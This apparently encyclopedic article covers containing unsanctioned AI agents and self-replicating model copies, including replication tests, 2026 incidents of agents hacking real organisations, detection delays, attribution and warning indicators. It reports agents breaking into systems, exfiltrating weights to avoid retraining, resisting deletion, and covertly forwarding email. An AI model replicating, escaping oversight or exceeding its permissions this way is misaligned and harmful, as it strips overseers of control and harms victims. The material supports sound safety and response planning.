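# Containment and quarantine of unsanctioned AI agents and model copies during a crisis

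## What unsanctioned agents and copies are, how they spread and what they need

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it take actions on computers over many steps. Companies use agents to write software and run servers, often for hours without anyone following each step. An agent is unsanctioned if it runs or acts without permission from those entitled to give it. Containment starts when prevention has failed, and developers, cloud companies, network operators or governments have to find such agents, stop them, cut off their resources and remove whatever remains.

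Most AI safety research aims to build models that behave as intended or to keep them under control while they work. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little research on managing systems that already operate outside human control, and most of the directly relevant work he found had appeared within the previous year.

### Agents, weights and copies

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer stores as a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running session is an instance, and a thousand instances can run from a single set of weights. A copy is a separate set of the weights, stored or running on other hardware. Ending an instance does not delete the weights. A copy on someone else's machine can still be used to start new instances after the original machine has been switched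 off.

A language model cannot read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot duplicate itself by writing them out. But an agent working in a console with access to the folder that holds its weights can copy the file and start a new instance from it. The copy is exact, so the weights do not change from one generation to the next as the genes of living things do.

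In the tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a working replica needed the model's weights, software to run the model, a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and the prompt that set the task. The weights took up the most space, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model copied. That fits on an ordinary laptop's disk, but running the model required two data-centre graphics processors.

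Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may lawfully hold a copy of such an open-weight model. These models are widely used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, in which open models accounted for about a third of all the text processed there in late 2025.

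### Three cases that need different responses

An agent may misbehave while still running on its developer's hardware. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an agent can do damage elsewhere, but it runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop it by shutting down its instances, provided that someone notices the misbehavior and the shutdown works.

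Once a copy of the weights reaches hardware outside the developer's control, the developer can no longer switch it off. Someone has to find the machine and persuade or compel its owner, or the owner's suppliers, to turn it off. Investigators have one advantage when a developer keeps its weights private, because a copy found on a stranger's server is itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

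With open-weight models, that advantage disappears. A person can lawfully download the weights, connect the model to tools, give it a goal and leave it running. Many machines hold identical files for legitimate reasons, so finding a copy does not prove misuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Refusals also offer little protection because, as Air and colleagues note, anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training by training the model further.

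A single incident can begin as one of these cases and lead to another. Air and colleagues also tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose weights stay on servers that Anthropic and OpenAI control. These agents could not copy their own weights, but they broke into a test machine and installed an open-weight Qwen model there instead. In a real incident like this, Anthropic or OpenAI could stop the intruding agent within minutes, but the Qwen replica would keep running.

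Most terms for the response come from computer security. Containment means stopping an agent or copy from acting further or spreading, whether or not anyone destroys it. Quarantine is a milder, reversible step in which responders isolate a suspected agent, copy or machine while they examine it. Interdiction blocks the computing power, accounts, money or network access that an agent or copy needs. Eradication removes every remaining copy, including dormant ones in storage. Gruetzemacher calls this last step threat neutralization and insists on separating it from containment, because if the authorities lift their restrictions while a copy survives, they are back roughly where they began.

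### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main expert review, defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Few unsanctioned agents would meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a slow and expensive recovery would count, as it does under the 2026 wording. Both editions say that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

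The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI casts the net much wider, covering any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, observe that a literal reader could apply this to things that have already happened, such as the coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant to go so far. Their playbook, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, divides the field into degrees:

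- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to stop.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers the maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

A loss of about $1.4 billion separates Deviation from the other categories. Stix and colleagues got this threshold by adjusting a figure from a 2011 US assessment of national risks for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. To classify published scenarios, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met some definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate economic losses. Eight fell in the bounded category, and the other four were extinction scenarios.

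The chart suggests more than its numbers support. Its axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. The chart therefore cannot show a severe event that is quickly stopped or a minor one that never ends, and these are among the more interesting possibilities for anyone planning a response. The cheapest scenario they plotted costs about $30 billion, so the $1.4 billion line does not come from the scenarios.

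The degrees line up fairly well with the 2026 definition. Deviation falls outside it because people regain control easily, and the bounded category corresponds to recovery at extreme cost. "Impossible" is somewhat broader than Apollo's strict category since, as Gruetzemacher remarks, a permanent loss of control might leave people alive but powerless. He concludes from the wording that scenarios where recovery is possible at extreme cost need a response plan, while for those where it is impossible, only protective work done beforehand can help. Most practical containment, though, would have to start while an incident is still a deviation and easy to stop, when nobody can be sure which category it would otherwise reach.

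### What an AI system needs in order to keep running

Gruetzemacher's approach to containment begins with what an advanced system would depend on. He lists five "survival dependencies":

1. data centres;
2. networks;
3. autonomous robots;
4. production;
5. the generation and distribution of electricity.

He argues that a system operating globally would need all five, but that some of them would be enough on their own for survival in one region or locality. They are ordered roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm everyone else.

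The list fits a system far more capable than any that researchers have tested. Robots and production would matter to an AI that had to keep running after people stopped repairing its machines and making its chips. The replicas that Air and colleagues produced needed much less. The largest model needed two processors, which cloud companies rent out for a combined $5 to $8 an hour, and the smaller ones ran on a single processor at $1 to $2 an hour. Once the transfer had finished, a replica needed only power and a working machine. Cutting its network connection would therefore stop it from spreading or doing harm elsewhere, but the model would keep running.

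How far the authorities can exploit these needs depends on how capable and how entrenched the system is. Gruetzemacher uses these two measures to distinguish four situations. A system with little of either is a "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown without posing a serious containment problem. A highly capable system that has only just broken free is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, a short period when it still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Speed matters most in this situation. A swarm of modestly capable agents replicating across cloud servers and consumer devices is hard to eliminate, even though each agent is easy to defeat. The worst case is a system that is both highly capable and deeply entrenched, which he expects to have prepared countermeasures. Whether real agents could ever form such a swarm depends on how well they can copy themselves.

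### What tests of self-replication have found

The idea of testing AI models for autonomous replication is a few years old. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of a November 2024 METR post. The post set out METR's "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

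Company policies have since put less weight on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test the parts of self-replication separately, including obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on other computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. However, a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence. Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2025 with an open-weight Qwen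 model and reported success in 70 percent of attempts, but they gave the agent access to the target machine at the start.

Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran each agent as a service on a computer cluster and told it to keep that service available. An automatic process then kept removing the agent's instances. The agent had to notice the losses, decide to counter them, launch at least one new instance, and finally set up a separate deployment that the removal process would not touch. Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 launched a new instance at least some of the time, but 14 never set up a separate deployment. Many kept adding instances to the deployment that the process was shrinking, and some created several new deployments when one would have been enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate on the final step, at 70 percent.

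These results overstate the danger because all the copying stayed inside a single cluster where the agents already had permission to issue commands, so the experiment did not test escape to hardware outside the cluster. They also understate it because none of the models was newer than May 2025.

The most demanding test so far is by Air and colleagues, published by Palisade Research in May 2026. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to extract login details, take full control of the server behind it, copy the weights across, install the software and get the replica to answer a question. The agents were told to do this, with the task framed in various ways. The figures below give the share of runs that ended in a working replica, excluding runs in which the model refused.

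| Model | Runs without refusal | Working replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

The agents usually managed to break in but often failed at later steps. Opus 4 found the model files in 35 of 36 runs but copied them in only 8. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs, but the replica answered in only 6. With the larger Qwen model, half of the runs that had taken over the server failed at the next step, which was to launch a second agent to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to timeouts and overfull working memory, problems that better software around the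 model can fix.

Excluding refusals makes the models look more capable of harm. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to about 15 percent. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the Qwen models, at least, refused inconsistently and complied when the researchers presented the task as a security exercise.

The important question for containment is whether a replica can make another. Starting from machines that earlier runs had taken over, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. Multiplying the success rates of all three steps suggests that a full chain would succeed about once in a thousand attempts with one try at each step, though a real agent could try again. In a separate demonstration with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, a chain started by a single prompt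 in Canada spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. That single successful run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where an intruder could reach them. Each also had processors able to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. The prompt named the machine to attack, so Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find suitable machines for itself. They think this is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A rogue frontier model would also have to get its own weights out of the developer's systems, which the API models in this experiment could not attempt.

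Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) appraised 19 earlier studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, checking whether each one measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and applied to real conditions. They rate loss of control overall as "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only as "speculative". These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not probability. Only two of the studies covered replication. The reviewers counted Pan's experiment as evidence that models can replicate autonomously, but they counted RepliBench as evidence against, because success at the component tasks did not amount to full replication.

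Their search ended in August 2025, so their rating does not take the Palisade experiment into account. The experiment demonstrates a complete sequence, including the break-in, which is much of what they found missing. A second positive study of similar quality would probably raise their rating one level. The experiment does not resolve their complaint about realism. They suspect that no study could do so responsibly, and a realistic test here would mean releasing a replicating agent on the open internet.

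The risk also depends on whether models try to escape, not only on whether they can. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. The UK institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. On this evidence, a person who deliberately sets an agent replicating is the more immediate danger.

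### How fast copies multiply

A simple model of growth shows what a response has to achieve. Let N be the number of running copies, b the number of new copies that each one makes per day, and d the rate at which responders remove copies, per copy per day. Then

dN/dt = (b − d)N, so that N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t).

The number of copies falls only if d is greater than b. The average copy survives for 1/d days, so for the number to fall, it must survive for less than 1/b days.

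Suppose copies double every day when nobody interferes. Then b is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and the critical survival time is 1.44 days.

| Average survival of a copy | d (per day) | Outcome when copies would otherwise double daily |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.25 | numbers double every 1.6 days |
| 2 days | 0.5 | numbers double every 3.6 days |
| 1.44 days | 0.693 | numbers hold steady |
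| 1 day | 1.0 | 1,000 copies fall to one in about 22 days |
| 12 hours | 2.0 | 1,000 copies fall to one in about 5 days |

Responders can raise d by finding and stopping copies, or lower b through interdiction, which makes new machines harder to get. If copies last a day on average and interdiction halves the copying rate, the number of copies falls from 1,000 to one in under 11 days instead of about 22.

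No one knows what b would be in practice. In the Palisade experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6 percent of the time would make about 1.5 copies a day, enough to double the population about every 11 hours. That assumes an endless supply of poorly defended machines with the right processors, so it is best treated as an upper bound for agents of that quality. The population could still grow at a much lower rate of copying. Air and colleagues quote an industry figure of 10 days for the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. If copies lasted 10 days on average, each would have to produce only slightly more than one successor in that time for the population to grow.

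The assumption that d stays constant is the most likely to fail. It implies that ten times as many copies means ten times as many removals, but a team of people can remove only so many. If responders can remove at most 500 copies a day, and the copies would otherwise double daily, the number of copies falls only while it is below about 720 (500 divided by 0.693). Above that, it grows despite the removals. This makes early action very valuable, along with measures that stop many copies at once. N also includes only running copies, so it can fall to zero while dormant ones remain.

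## Finding unsanctioned agents and identifying where they come from

Responders cannot remove a copy until someone finds it. When copies double daily, responders have about a day and a half on average, and detection alone can use up that time. Most of the break-ins by agents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities.

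### How long detection took in 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI staff had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public files. The company says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. Staff there read the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening.

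Anthropic found its case sooner after it started looking. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models at three organisations. The models were doing exercises set up by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, in which a model has to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*, the earliest incidents date from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed them.

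Google's Gemini did much the same in May, also in tests by Irregular. It guessed a password at one real company and used login details it found online at two others. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

The delays in the table run from the date of the act. Where only the month is known, they are ranges.

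| Case | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 24 September (97 days) | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July (12–17 weeks) | 30 July (13–17 weeks) | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July (about 8–13 weeks) | 18 September (16–20 weeks) | Irregular, which told Google |

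The Australian prime minister said OpenAI's email came 84 days after the breach. That figure counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. With both dates in Australian time, the delay was 83 days.

No victim or government raised the alarm in these cases. The AI companies found the break-ins while reviewing old records because of a different incident. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began its own review when OpenAI disclosed that attack. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told four AI companies about the problem in late July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's monitoring detected it,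 so Anthropic's discovery probably led to the warning that Google received.

One conspicuous attack therefore exposed several quiet ones, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. The table can include only break-ins that somebody eventually found, so typical delays may be longer than it suggests. However, the agents in it were not spreading. If one copy had started doubling on 19 June, even at a rate of only once every ten days, there would have been about 42 copies by the time OpenAI documented the breach.

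Disclosure added further weeks of delay. Google saw no need to go public because Gemini's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped it, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. It made sure the three companies knew, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour, with six reports but nothing about Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. There are security reasons for withholding details of an unrepaired flaw, but other possible victims cannot search their own systems for a problem they have not heard about.

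### What each observer can see

Developers have the fullest view of agents on their own machines, where they can record every command an agent runs, the traffic that leaves their network, and the model's written reasoning before it acts. These signals can arrive within minutes if somebody is watching. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its cyber tests, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The hour covers only the institute's response, and the transfers may have begun some time earlier. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it presumably had good reason to watch the traffic.

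Records are of little use until someone reads them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find its three incidents, and has said it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts beforehand. According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity in July, six days after its agents had finished compromising Hugging Face. The same article describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Only the developer could have caught this, because the agent never ran the scripts and left nothing for outsiders to see.

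A model's written reasoning does not fully show what it is doing. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes an Anthropic technique that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that two Claude models sometimes believed they were being tested without saying so in their answers. Such tools give a developer a second, partial source of evidence, but they require access to the model's internals. If a copy is running on someone else's hardware, the developer can see neither its written reasoning nor its internal activity.

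Cloud providers can see accounts, payments, rented processors and traffic volumes, but usually not what their customers compute. A copy that rents its own machine looks like any new customer with a small bill who is lawfully running an open-weight model. If a copy has taken over an existing customer's server, the provider may see a transfer of about a hundred gigabytes, followed by heavy processor use on a machine that had been idle. A legitimate installation looks the same, so the customer may be the only one who knows that nobody ordered the installation.

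Other suppliers see even smaller pieces of an agent's activity. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model tried a free phone-number service and several ways of paying for a number before it found an email provider that did not ask for one. Each of those companies saw at most a failed sign-up or payment, so the pattern would have been clear only to someone who could connect the attempts.

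Victims hold traces of the intrusion, such as logins, altered files and unexpected requests to their servers, but they often miss them. Claude got into one company through weak passwords, and a login with the right password looks like one from a customer or an employee. In Australia, the government's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Air and colleagues' industry median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion covers only the intrusions that companies detect.

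Automated scanning did far better in one instance. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including one at a security company whose own scanner installed new packages automatically. Claude had already used credentials from that company to get further into its infrastructure. PyPI's systems recognised the package as malicious without needing to know that an AI had written it. Such defences are therefore useful against unsanctioned agents, but nobody can tell from their alerts that an unsanctioned agent is running.

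Intelligence agencies and police mostly depend on what the others report. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, heard about the Medicare breach on 15 September, 88 days after it happened, and then had to ask OpenAI for context. Security staff had treated the matter as an ordinary software flaw with "low" impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told the institute.

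Agencies can still help in ways that a company cannot, by comparing reports from many victims, compelling some suppliers to hand over records, and drawing on sources inside foreign governments. Graves points out that routine monitoring failed to catch Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for over two decades, and that the FBI caught him through evidence from a Russian source. Financial investigation helped expose Aldrich Ames at the CIA. An uncontrolled AI has no handler or disgruntled colleague who might inform on it, so human sources would be useful mainly for ruling out a state's involvement. Following payments seems more promising, at least for copies that rent the machines they run on.

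### Person, state or uncontrolled AI

Attribution starts with the machine that carried out an attack, which may itself belong to a victim. Investigators who obtain the machine can compare any weights on it with those of known models. An exact match identifies the model, but further training changes the weights and makes the comparison harder. The matched model may also not be the one that broke in. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT agents left behind Qwen replicas, and an investigator who found only a replica would wrongly identify Qwen as the intruder.

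Working out whose purpose the agent served is harder still. A prompt recovered from the machine could show that a person ordered the attack. But an agent can write the prompt for its next replica, so investigators might have to trace a chain of copies back to the original instruction. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal proposal published in November 2026, describes how this trail can disappear. A company has to register a subsidiary, but the proposal notes that an agent can create further agents without any registration or record of the authority under which each one acts, and that the person legally responsible may not know they exist.

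Attribution was easy in the three incidents above because the developers or their contractor found their agents in their own records. Nobody holds equivalent records for an open-weight model that a stranger runs on a rented server. A state that had launched an attack could also claim that it had lost control of an agent, and investigators would struggle to disprove this from technical traces alone.

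### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Governments may have to respond before they know who is attacking. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour, two-turn run, the players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

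In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

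Before the attribution, the players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

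The players thought these options were mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players also leaned towards more aggressive measures when they did not know whether further attacks would follow, so delayed attribution risks a more aggressive response.

They did identify some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. These were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale and wanted to know which ones could be switched off selectively.

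After the attribution, every group wanted to counterattack and to cooperate with other countries, including China, but the players did not know how to attack the agents effectively. They asked for a pre-arranged confidential channel to Beijing and backup systems to restore infrastructure. They also wanted to understand the AI's goals in case they could communicate with it. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate the response. Across the runs, players stressed that the government would depend on network owners for information about the AI's behaviour, and perhaps on AI companies for the expertise to analyse it.

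The exercise shows what measures informed people would want in such a crisis, but RAND did not test whether those measures would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The organisers also changed details between runs. More importantly, the players received a reliable attribution after a week. In 2026, OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and the Australian government learned of it only because the company sent an email. A real council might have to rely on the no-regret steps for much longer than the exercise suggests.

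### Counting agents that copy, split and merge

To tell whether containment is working, responders need to know how many agents remain, but what counts as one agent is not obvious. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent improve a home internet connection. It launches seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on a GPT model and works with a group of small Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this collection has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and no company or program claims the agent that approved the connection. The Claude agents could count as one actor, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

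Hardware alone doesn't show where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues note that even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which tries to forecast how many AI individuals there will be, faces the same problem because one machine can also run several separate models. It considers measuring total computation instead, which avoids having to separate agents, but someone still has to work out what a given amount of computation means.

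The right unit for containment depends on the task. Responders have to end running instances to stop an attack in progress, and find every stored set of weights to prevent a restart. A court needs to identify the people responsible, who may be few even if there are thousands of agents. Machines are probably the most practical unit for a search, because each has an address and an owner, and responders can check it for both running instances and stored weights.

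No search will find every machine, but two searches can help to estimate how many remain. Biologists use this method for animals: they mark the ones they catch and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one search finds n₁ affected machines, an independent search finds n₂, and m machines appear in both. The estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m.

If cloud providers find 200 machines, security companies find 150, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000. Together they have found 320, so about 680 are still undetected. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every machine is equally likely to be found. If both tend to find the same conspicuous machines, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Searches for suspicious network traffic would also miss dormant copies. Copies that multiply between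 the two searches would distort the result, so the searches need to happen close together in time.

### What agent identifiers would solve

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might require. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

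They propose to provide both through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others. Anyone could then trace a certified action to the owner. Thick identity would emerge more slowly. The managing AIs would need the corporation's money and computing power to reach their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Corporations whose managing AIs chose badly would waste their resources and fail.

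For containment, certificates are mostly useful for ruling out legitimate agents. If every legitimate agent carried one, a cloud provider could check an unexplained workload for a certificate and contact the owner within minutes. A missing certificate would be grounds for suspicion, and if a certified agent misbehaved, its owner could shut it down. This would work only if nearly everyone took part, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

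Certificates are much less useful against an agent that ignores the rules. Someone who starts a rogue agent would be unlikely to register it, and open-weight models can run without a certificate. A stolen certificate would point investigators to the wrong owner, which is a realistic risk because Claude obtained working credentials in two of the incidents Anthropic disclosed. The argument for thick identity similarly depends on AIs having to obtain resources through their corporations, but the Palisade replicas ran on computers that the agents had taken over. A certificate identifies an owner or a corporation, so it also would not reveal how many copies were acting under it.

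### Seven warning indicators

Another approach is to look for behaviour that might come before a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory signal danger, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. The institute lists seven indicators and says that all of them have appeared in experiments, research and products already in use. The table adds what evidence each would leave and who could see it.

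| Indicator | Likely evidence | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Reasoning or internal activity that conflicts with the model's stated aims | The developer, in part |
| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or operators | Conversation records; complaints | The operator; sometimes the target |
| Deception: producing false beliefs in people | A statement that conflicts with an independent record | Anyone who has both |
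| Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Activity that continues after an order to stop | The operator, once it tries to stop the agent |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access or resources beyond set limits | New accounts, stolen credentials, unexplained payments or computing | Developers, suppliers and victims |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation | A harmful or unwanted action | Victims see the action; its cause is in the developer's records |
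| Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing alignment during use | Changing results on repeated tests | Whoever can test the model over time |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most useful of these for finding agents outside a developer's control, because it leaves traces with several organisations and an agent can hardly spread without it. Mythos 5's attempts to get a phone number were an example, though nobody connected them at the time. Scheming is the least useful, because a model that successfully hides its aims gives an outside observer nothing to report. Evidence of self-preserving behaviour may be clear, but it arrives only after someone has tried to stop the agent and failed.

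The cause of an action is often uncertain even with full records. In two of the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it wrongly concluded that the testers had meant to include that company in the test. A break-in like this could result from an ordinary misunderstanding or from goal misgeneralisation, and the victim's logs would look the same either way. Repeating the same tests on the same system can measure drift, but responders could not test a copy they had not yet found.

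The institute combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

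The 2026 incidents fit this scale badly. Anthropic's and Google's models were taking part in evaluations, which points to level 1, yet they broke into systems that real companies were using. Claude stole credentials and ran malicious code on other people's machines, and someone could reasonably call that measurable harm and assign level 4. The levels depend partly on where the model was running and partly on what it did, and these point to different levels when an agent gets out of a test. Anyone using the scale to trigger action would need to decide beforehand which criterion counts.

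## False alarms, misses and the threshold for acting

Almost any sign of an unsanctioned agent can also come from a legitimate one, so responders may stop a legitimate system (a false alarm) or fail to stop an unsanctioned one (a miss). How often each happens depends partly on the detector and partly on the base rate, the share of monitored systems that are unsanctioned. When the base rate is very low, most alarms are false even if the detector is excellent.

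### Why most flags are false

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 million agents are running and 10 of them are unsanctioned. A detector flags 99 percent of the unsanctioned agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. On average it flags 9.9 real targets and about 10,000 innocent agents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged agent is unsanctioned:

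P(unsanctioned | flag) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001.

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. At 15 minutes per flag, analysts would need 2,500 hours to review them all, and the detector might produce a new batch the next day.

A follow-up check can shorten the list. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the unsanctioned agents that reach it and wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. That leaves about 9 true flags and 10 false ones, so a confirmed flag has a 47 percent chance of being right. About one of the ten unsanctioned agents is missed. Further checks would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms, but each would also miss more unsanctioned agents.

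These results change a great deal with the base rate:

| Unsanctioned agents among 10 million | Chance that a flag is right | Chance after the follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99% |

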